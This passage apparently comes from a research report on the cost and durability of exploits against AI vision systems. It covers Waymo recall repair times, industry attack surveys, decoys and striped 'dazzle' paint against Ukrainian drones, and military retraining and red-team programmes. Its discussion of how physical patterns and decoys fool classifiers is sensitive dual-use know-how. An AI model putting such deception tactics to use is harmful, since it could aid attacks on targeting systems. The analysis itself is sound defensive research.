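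The whole process took 56 days, 38 of which passed before Waymo decided to send the repair. The construction-zone repair took 79 days from the first incident, and updating the cars took the last 13. That step was the shorter part in both cases, but it still took nearly two weeks, even though Waymo owns every vehicle and can reach all of them. RAND's researchers had expected an army to distribute a repair within hours. Waymo presumably took longer because a staged release lets engineers catch a bad update before it reaches the whole fleet, an understandable precaution after the August release.

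Delays like those would be very expensive for an operator facing the hypothetical deceiver. If a fix took 56 days, the deceiver would protect 168 trucks at three a day and gain $8.2 million, four times what it spent on finding the exploit. If the fix took three days, as Cylance's did, the deceiver would protect nine trucks and lose most of its investment. But Cylance's three days are counted from when someone told the company exactly what was wrong. Waymo's delay is counted from the first incident, which makes it the better guide to what an operator would face in the field.

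Waymo's faster remedy was to stop driving where the cars failed. It restricted freeway driving on 19 May, one day after the seven cars entered the closed lanes, and began to lift the restriction on 25 June. It handled flooded roads similarly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road might slow down for deep water without stopping. While engineers worked on a full remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and NHTSA recorded that every affected car had this interim update by 20 April. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reported in May that the permanent repair was still in development.

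A taxi company that keeps its cars off freeways for a month loses fares and makes slower trips. If an army grounded its drones for five weeks, the deceiver would have what it wanted. It would not need to keep using the exploit, because as long as fear of it kept the drones grounded, they could not attack any of its trucks, including the unpainted ones.

### Failures that continued after the repair

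Incidents with school buses continued after the update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, which had documented 19 incidents. Five of them happened after 5 November, when Waymo told the district in writing that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, because the last ones received it on 17 November.

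That explanation can't account for an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children. It then sent a query to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. Human review is the usual safeguard against a model's mistakes, but here a person's mistake overrode the car's correct decision to stop.

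In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to establish whether the repair had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the repair. The repair may still have reduced the incidents, because the defect had caused known incidents for only eight weeks before the repair was complete, and the regulator's investigation then stayed open for almost another year. The weekly rate could have fallen by more than half and most of the incidents would still have come after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and the inquiry has not reached a finding. The records establish that the repair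 failed to end the incidents, but not how many of the later ones had the same cause.

The freeway repair, which Waymo finished on 29 June, has a clearer history of failure. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said three cars had entered an active construction zone "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall for 4,488 cars.

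KataGo had a similar problem when it learned to handle the rings it had trained on, then lost to slightly different ones. Waymo has not published enough about the causes to show that its cars failed in the same way, and the November incidents may have a separate origin. Whatever the cause, the company repaired the cars in June and they drove into closed lanes again in October. Ordinary roadworks varied enough for this to happen without anyone searching for a way around the repair.

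Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for cars that misunderstood officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer and then lost sight of them when something blocked its view. Waymo had completed this repair on 6 November, before the public heard of the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The repair for the first recall had no completion date, although it involved the same cars and engineers. An average repair time for "AI flaws" would hide this difference, which operators need to know about.

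### How often firms report attacks

Cases like these come to light one at a time, but surveys of companies can help show how common deliberate attacks are. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), and only around one in twenty had experienced an attack aimed at a model itself. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), by Grosse and other researchers, combined published reports with newly collected ones and still had only 32 security incidents to analyse. Many of those resulted from neglect of ordinary security practice.

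Other surveys give much higher figures. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 13 percent of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8 percent did not know whether they had suffered one. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, reported in 2024 that 77 percent of the businesses it surveyed had identified a breach of their AI in the previous year.

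The surveys counted different things, so their results don't show a sudden rise in attacks. IBM sampled only organisations that had already suffered a data breach, and nearly all of those with an AI breach lacked proper access controls on the system. An intruder who steals data through a badly protected chatbot has breached an AI application without fooling a model. HiddenLayer's figure probably includes many such cases, and the company has a commercial interest in a high number. Grosse and colleagues' figure is a better estimate for exploits that make a model misread its input, though their sample of 139 people was small and respondents could report only what they had noticed.

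A low rate of reported attacks also doesn't mean the exploits are hard to find. Criminals have cheaper ways to make money from a company than fooling its image classifier, much as RAND's researchers thought armies would have cheaper ways to hide a vehicle. An army losing trucks to AI-guided drones has a far stronger motive to look for exploits than anyone in these surveys.

### Advantages that armies often lack

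The civilian operators could see their failures. Waymo had its own monitoring, and police officers, reporters, parents and school-bus cameras that film passing cars could also spot errors. It still took more than five weeks after the first school-bus incident to decide on a repair. When a drone misses a truck and flies on, there are no bystanders to report the error, and its operator may not receive the images if the drone has lost its radio link or destroyed itself on another target.

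Waymo could also update its cars at any time and check its records to see which software each one was running. Military operators often can't count on being able to do either. Waymo could threaten protesters with the police, and Cylance could count on Skylight to withhold the detail that criminals needed. An enemy that paints a truck to deceive a military system faces no prosecution for it, and will publish its exploit only if that serves its purposes.

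The records also omit every exploit that nobody noticed, which probably biases the repair times downwards. Waymo's repair times of 56 and 79 days are counted from the first incident it knows about. If someone had found the Cylance bypass in 2018 and used it sparingly, the public history would look the same. Conspicuous failures, such as a taxi stranded by a cone, almost always reach the records, while exploits used for concealment, for which the argument from reuse is strongest, reach them least often.

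## Reports from the battlefield and from military programmes

Many reports from the war in Ukraine describe cheap tricks against drones and missiles. Prices are the best-documented part of the record. Few reports compare protected targets with unprotected ones, and both armies have reasons to hide what works.

### Decoys and the price of shooting them down

Russia mixes unarmed decoys with the Shahed attack drones it launches at Ukraine. The main decoys are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, according to Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make a flimsy decoy look like an armed drone. ABC News' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* reported that neither radar operators nor electronics experts could tell which drones in the air were armed. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated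 Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were armed, so about 40 percent were decoys.

The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while one American Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, according to Just Security. If a Patriot shoots down a $10,000 decoy, the cost-exchange ratio for Russia is 1 to 300. The missiles are also scarce. Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the most advanced type in a year, while Ukraine fired about 700 in four winter months. Each missile used on a decoy cannot be used against ballistic missiles, which Ukraine has no other way to stop.

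Ukraine has responded mainly by making interception cheaper. It uses pickup trucks with heavy machine guns (Vakulina, 2026, *Affordable and efficient*) and now also small drones that chase and destroy other drones. These interceptors went from prototype to mass production within a few months in 2025, according to *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful* (Star Tribune). One of the newest, the ZIRKA, finds and follows its target automatically, according to *Russia's Shaheds cost $10,000 each* (Euromaidan Press).

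| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gerbera or Parodiya decoy | Under $10,000 | Maurin |
| Armed Shahed | About $10,000 | Euromaidan Press |
| Patriot missile | Over $3 million | Just Security |
| Sting interceptor drone | About $2,500 | Just Security |
| ZIRKA interceptor drone | $2,000 | Euromaidan Press |
| Cheapest interceptor drones | $1,000 | Star Tribune |

If each of December's 2,066 decoys had drawn one Patriot missile, Ukraine would have wasted $6.2 billion, compared with $5.2 million if each had drawn one Sting. Ukraine would have been fooled just as often in both cases, so an operator that can't tell real targets from false ones can still limit its losses by using cheaper weapons. The argument from reuse, which covers only the cost of deceiving, omits this option. Cheaper weapons help only against false targets, because a lower price doesn't stop a drone from missing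 a real target such as a truck.

Whether a decoy still pays for Russia depends on its price. A $10,000 decoy that absorbs one Sting costs Russia four times what the Sting costs Ukraine. But Euromaidan Press' *Russia plans to use 10,000 Chinese tech-based decoy drones* puts the price of a Gerbera decoy at a tenth of an armed drone's. If an armed drone costs $10,000, the decoy costs $1,000, which is less than the Sting. Neither comparison includes the possibility that the decoy may also help an armed drone get through by occupying an interceptor.

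Ukraine also uses decoys on the ground. Its Patriot units build dummy launchers and radars from painted wood, metal and broken equipment, according to an article by two American air defence officers for the Modern War Institute at West Point. By May 2025 Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and they claimed as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. The officers attribute the excess claims to the decoys. That is plausible, but armies also exaggerate their successes when no decoy is involved.

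These decoys can be imperfect because jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video. A team stays near each dummy battery to move the equipment around, and after a strike it tends the wreckage as if the battery had been real. Each decoy therefore requires soldiers' time as well as wood, and puts those soldiers in some danger.

Decoys can also imitate targets as small as a single soldier. Miller reported in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (November 2026) that Russian forces were placing mannequins in trenches. A mannequin in an old uniform probably costs less than a $500 attack drone, so it could pay for itself if it draws a single strike.

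None of this establishes that decoys fool AI. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, argues that armies should aim deception at the enemy's whole automated chain of sensing and classification. Maurin writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result", and the experience behind the argument involved deceiving people. In January 2025, near Pokrovsk, Maurin made a fake radio call for help from a trench that either side might have held. Two minutes later, a drone's heat camera showed Russian soldiers coming out to check the trench, which revealed that they held it.

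Maurin expects a new false signature to work, if at all, only when the enemy first encounters it, and expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise it afterwards. Maurin also hypothesises that even a decoy the system rejects may take up some of its computing capacity or an analyst's attention.

### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

The clearest attempt to fool an AI model in the field began in late May 2026, when photographs of Russian supply trucks with bold white stripes appeared on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks and at least two patterns, one with broadly straight stripes like a zebra's and another with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of each truck, including the wheels and tyres.

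British warships carried similar patterns from 1917, known as "dazzle" paint, which left a ship easy to see but made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge its course and speed. The patterns on the trucks are apparently meant to stop a drone's software from recognising them as trucks.

Ukraine began attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of the drones it used was the American-made Hornet, a polystyrene aircraft that carries a warhead and costs $6,000, according to RFE/RL. The Hornet's AI may flag an object, a person selects it, and the drone then dives on it without further steering. This could let one person supervise several drones.

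The paint might interfere with either the search or the dive. Newdick thinks the Russians mainly want to avoid detection during the search. A Russian military blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage*, which reprints a France 24 report, said the paint was meant to confuse Hornets, which use AI in the last phase of flight. To find a truck, the software has to match what the camera sees to what it learned in training. But once a person has selected the truck, the software may only need to follow the same patch of the image, and high-contrast stripes could make that easier.

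Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the model was trained on. His explanation doesn't require a computed pattern, and nobody has reported that Russia computed one. Russian units seem to have copied the idea of stripes rather than an exact design. The discovery cost was therefore close to zero, and the per-object cost was some white paint and a few hours' work.

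Stripes like these might also transfer well between different drones, because they should confuse any model trained only on images of plain green trucks, whereas a computed pattern exploits the particular model it was made for. They aren't necessarily reliable, though. In the digital tests of car-roof patches, random patterns lowered a detector's confidence, but lower confidence isn't always enough to hide a vehicle. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the paint thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms at all.

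Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that military models may be especially easy to confuse because their makers have to keep the list of permitted targets narrow. An engineer who trains a model to find military buses doesn't want it to generalise to school buses. The roads that Ukraine attacks also carry civilian traffic, so a model that treated anything shaped like a truck as a target would find the painted trucks and many civilian ones.

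### How long the paint should last

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. The operator would have to retrain its model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the design and the operator would have to retrain again. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces kept testing new camouflage and that Ukraine kept adapting, but would not discuss specifics.

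The operator might even exceed the old detection rate, because the paint could itself mark each truck as a target. Newdick points out that a drone could learn to look for the stripes, which appear only on Russian vehicles and look like nothing else on the battlefield.

Suppose, using invented figures, that drones destroy 1 percent of plain trucks each day, that a truck is worth $100,000 and that painting stripes on it halves its risk. The paint saves about $500 per truck per day, so a $1,000 paint job pays for itself in two days. If Ukraine needs a week to retrain its drones, the deceiver gains about $2,500 per truck in that time. But if the new model makes a striped truck twice as likely to be hit as a plain one, the deceiver loses an extra $1,000 per truck per day, and the gain is gone after two and a half days. Quick repair alone therefore can't make such a cheap exploit unattractive,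 but a repair that the deceiver fails to notice can.

Training a model to detect stripes has its own risk. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned in the France 24 report that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might flag similar shapes, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. The deceiver could cause more false detections by painting the same stripes on worthless objects.

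Retraining may also not work against patterns that keep changing, since repairs to KataGo failed against new variants of the ring exploit. An operator could try to protect the model against all such patterns by training it on trucks covered in thousands of artificial ones, so that it has to rely on shape. But the more appearances the model accepts as trucks, the harder it becomes to prevent it from mistaking De Cubber's school buses for them.

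Heat cameras could also weaken the paint's protection without Ukraine having to retrain anything, because they detect warm engines and bodies. Marijan expects stripes to offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat. But Long and colleagues' foam board showed that colours can also produce a heat pattern in sunlight, so such a camera may still detect the stripes to some extent. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said the outcome depends on how drones combine their cameras and whether the paint itself reduces a truck's heat signature.

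The other weakness is that a striped truck is much more conspicuous to a person than a green one, so the paint makes sense only where people aren't watching. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, July 2026) noted that people still flew battlefield drones by remote control. A pilot who watches the whole flight needs no software to recognise a zebra-striped truck. A person supervising several drones may look only at what the software flags, so a truck the software misses could pass unseen. The paint should therefore become more useful as armies assign more drones to each person.

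They have a strong reason to do so. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that every drone so far needs at least one human operator, and that drone units absorb trained people whom both armies lack. The article also reports that both armies rely on more expensive scout drones for reconnaissance and are trying to destroy each other's. A force that uses a few good sensors to check the work of many cheap drones therefore has to protect the aircraft that carry those sensors.

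### What happened to the trucks

Ukraine's attacks on Russian trucks increased after the paint appeared. Euromaidan Press' *Russia bet 50 vehicles that the drones would miss* cites Clément Molin, who checks videos of the strikes and counted 600 cargo trucks destroyed or damaged in June 2026 (20 a day) and another 240 in the first week of July (34 a day). The article says that Russia was adding cages to trucks, guarding convoys with gun teams and using back roads, but it doesn't mention the paint.

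Around 8 July, Ukrainian drones hit more than 50 Russian vehicles that had gathered near the Donetsk ring road in daylight. Euromaidan Press' *28 tanks in single day* later put Russia's losses in July at nearly 14,000 vehicles, the highest monthly total of the war. At Molin's rate, confirmed hits on cargo trucks would total only about 1,060 a month, so the total depends heavily on which vehicles people count and what evidence they accept.

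None of these figures shows whether the paint protected any trucks. Hits could have risen because Ukraine launched more drones, even if each drone was less likely to hit a truck. A useful test would compare painted and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. If a tenth of the trucks had stripes but only a twentieth of the trucks hit were striped, the paint might be working. The public record contains no count of the painted trucks on the road, and strike videos are a poor sample because there is no strike to film when a drone passes over a truck without attacking. Units may also have painted the trucks bound for the most dangerous roads, which would make effective paint look useless.

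The increase does show that stripes did not make Russian supply traffic safe. Either too few trucks had them, or they didn't work well enough against Ukraine's mix of cameras, software and people.

### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with its bombers. Satellite images from around August 2023 showed old tyres covering the wings of aircraft at their bases, including a Tu-95 at Engels. Newdick's publication, *The War Zone*, suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with a stored image. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported this explanation in September 2024, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above with tyres on its wings.

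Moore was describing how models behave, and did not cite a missile that had missed. The remark is still useful evidence of how long exploits last, because a senior American official still considered the trick a problem for many models a year after the images became public. An exploit can evidently stay useful long after it is widely known if nobody has made fixing it a priority.

The economics favour the deceiver more with bombers than with trucks. Scrap tyres cost almost nothing, although ground crews presumably have to remove them before each flight and put them back afterwards. A bomber is worth so much that even a small reduction in the risk to it would justify the labour. Raising the cost per object would not deter the practice, just as it would not for an expensive radar.

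Moore also worried, Newdick reports, that programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time on computer vision and gain very little, because the next pattern would undo their work. Humphreys describes the same cycle for trucks. The deceiver chooses when to start each round and needs only paint or rubbish, while the operator needs new images, engineers and tests to respond. In Go, finding exploits took far more computation than repairing them. Crude physical tricks may reverse that, because they require hardly any search.

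### How alike the drones are

The argument from reuse assumes that thousands of drones run the same model. Armies don't publish their software, so most of the evidence comes from wreckage and procurement plans. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on both.

The most relevant case CSIS describes is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no equipment for a person to control them. The drones have flown where navigation signals were jammed, selected targets by themselves, and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. CSIS concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

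That conflicts with Meduza's statement that every drone needs a human operator. CSIS's conclusion is hedged and concerns one type of drone, while Meduza describes drone warfare in general, so both could be nearly right. If the V2U works as CSIS believes, no person would notice if it were deceived into ignoring a striped truck or attacking a crude dummy. The visual markings may also be a weakness, since Ukraine could in principle copy them.

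The teardowns also show that armies recover each other's drones intact enough to study. CSIS counted 705 components relevant to AI in recovered Russian systems. American companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory hardware, mostly ordinary commercial parts. A deceiver can therefore buy the same processor that the enemy uses and test exploits on it at a realistic speed, but would still have to extract the model's parameters from a drone's memory.

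Russian developers often start from models whose parameters anyone can download. CSIS names Llama and Mistral from Western companies, and Qwen and DeepSeek from Chinese ones. These are best known as language models, so their use in government and military applications doesn't show that two kinds of drone share an image detector. But if developers of recognition models also start from a few free ones, drones from competing workshops could share weaknesses, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' classifiers did after learning from the same teacher model.

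Other parts of the CSIS study suggest more variety. Civilian engineers and volunteers initially develop many Russian drones, and the state pays for mass production only after a design has worked in combat. Developers then change the designs often in response to reports from the front. If the Russian army fields a dozen such projects, it probably has a dozen groups of identical drones, each of which changes every few months. An exploit that worked against one group might not work against another.

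Standardisation would reduce this variety. Russia plans to build about 130,000 larger drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, under a single certification system. CSIS also found that manufacturers reuse one successful design in several roles, with small changes to the airframe and software. An attack drone and a reconnaissance drone could therefore look different but run the same recognition model.

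The available evidence supports the assumption that drones of the same type and production batch carry identical models. It gives much less support to the idea that one exploit would fool a whole army's drones, and it doesn't settle how uniform either side's models are.

### How fast a navy can retrain its drones

The best public figures on repairing military AI models come from underwater mine-hunting. The US Navy uses unmanned underwater vehicles with models that search sonar images for mines. A model that works over a sandy seabed may fail over rock or debris, and enemies can lay new kinds of mine. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, therefore started Project AMMO with the Navy in 2022 to speed up retraining.

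Doug Beck, then the DIU's director, said that teams used to take the software out of an uncrewed vehicle, mail it to engineers and get it back six months later (Taylor, 2024, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*). New tools cut this to one or two weeks, and to six days in an exercise with Australia. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a similar result for an exercise in autumn 2023, a 97 percent reduction from six months to a few days.

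Radio signals don't reach a vehicle deep under water, so the Navy sends it a new model when it surfaces. Crews previously had to take the vehicle out of the sea to update it, according to a Bloomberg report republished by gCaptain. Users of attack drones that fly without a radio link can likewise load a new model only before take-off. Because such a drone flies only once, an army can also fix its fleet by putting the new model into the next batch and using up the old drones. With a month's stock in the warehouse, that would take a month unless someone unpacked and updated the stored drones.

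The published figures don't all measure the same thing. *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, by Domino Data Lab, the project's main software supplier, gives separate figures for retraining, which fell from 12 months to 6 days, and for sending the model to the vehicles, which fell from 6 months to 6 days. If one step follows the other, a complete repair takes 12 days. RAND's researchers were therefore roughly right about retraining but too optimistic in expecting distribution to take only hours.

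These times come from officials and a company with an interest in the project's success, and the faster ones partly reflect exercises. They also exclude the time engineers take to notice that the model needs retraining, which becomes the slow step once retraining is this fast. With the $2 million exploit and three trucks a day, the hypothetical deceiver would protect 36 trucks in 12 days and lose $236,000. If the operator first took 20 days to notice, the deceiver would protect 96 trucks and make $2.7 million.

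Failures are easier to notice in mine-hunters than in attack drones, because mine-hunters bring back images for sailors to review and other vehicles can search the same patch of seabed again. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Navy's software also monitors how well different models perform in the field and identifies failures.

Fast repair is expensive to set up. The DIU's first production contracts with five companies had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Domino received another $16.5 million in 2025, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025), and in April 2026 the Navy awarded it a contract worth up to $99.7 million. The repair cost estimated from the Go ratio covers only computation, not the people, data and software that make a six-day repair possible. The Navy can spread this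 expense over many repairs and vehicles, just as a deceiver spreads F over many trucks.

The 2026 contract followed the war between the United States and Iran, after which the Navy had to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. This was an illustration, not a record of what the Navy had done. It also assumes that the Navy has enough images of Iranian mines. Humphreys sees the same difficulty in obtaining thousands of images of painted trucks.

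Ukraine may repair its models faster because its drones collect new images in combat every day. Newdick notes that developers can combine such combat data with training in simulated scenes. Brave1 says it adapts continuously, but that is too vague to compare with the Navy's six days.

### Plans to fool military AI, and tests of it

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), treat the enemy's AI as a target in its own right. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes this approach, called "counter-AI warfare", which consists of attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. An attack on data might use coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to imitate the other vehicle's engine vibration. An attack on an algorithm uses inputs designed to exploit the model's weak points. Attacks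 on computing power range from missile strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that keep enemy computers busy.

These methods have different costs. Coatings and emitters have to go on every vehicle, so their c is substantial. A designed input comes closest to the reusable exploit in the argument. A jammer's cost depends on the area and time it has to cover, and hiding one more truck inside that area costs nothing extra. The operator therefore can't make jamming more expensive by forcing the deceiver to equip each truck, but a jammer reveals its position by transmitting.

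Most of the products that Chinese companies sell for this purpose are physical, including camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor, radar reflectors, smoke generators and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. Buyers pay for each of these repeatedly. Other companies sell software that automatically generates inputs to test whether they fool a model. They market it as a defence, but it could also help a deceiver find exploits, which would lower F.

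In one night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground, the PLA's Red Force filled the range with decoy guns and false unit signatures. The opposing Blue Force, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys and exposed its own positions. When the exercise stopped, Blue had lost more than half its fire units. The account comes from the Red commander and doesn't separate the AI's mistakes from those of the people using it. But it shows that decoys can help a force locate the enemy's units, a benefit that a cost-exchange ratio leaves out.

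The PLA is preparing its own troops to face the same tactics. A drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023, and Chinese military writers want exercises in which officers practise overruling bad advice from AI. Such training, like the human approval that Scharre proposed, helps much more against decoys than against concealment.

American tests of fielded systems began later than laboratory research on the same weaknesses. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced SABER, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA acknowledged that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model, so the results might not hold in real operations. It also said that nobody had a well-developed way to assess the AI systems the military was already using.

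SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. Over 24 months, the team is to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in a series of exercises under battlefield conditions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to models that classify or detect things, such as computer vision models, and excludes language models. It also allows attacks on the system around a model, such as tampering with the computer that runs it, so a successful attack in SABER won't always involve fooling the model with a physical object.

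BAE Systems received a SABER contract dated 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that the contract is worth $3.9 million. That sum pays for techniques, tools and skilled people, so it is not the price of one exploit, but it is among the few public prices for this kind of work. It suggests that the $2 million discovery cost in the invented example is at least the right order of magnitude for a careful search, although striped paint cost almost nothing to discover.
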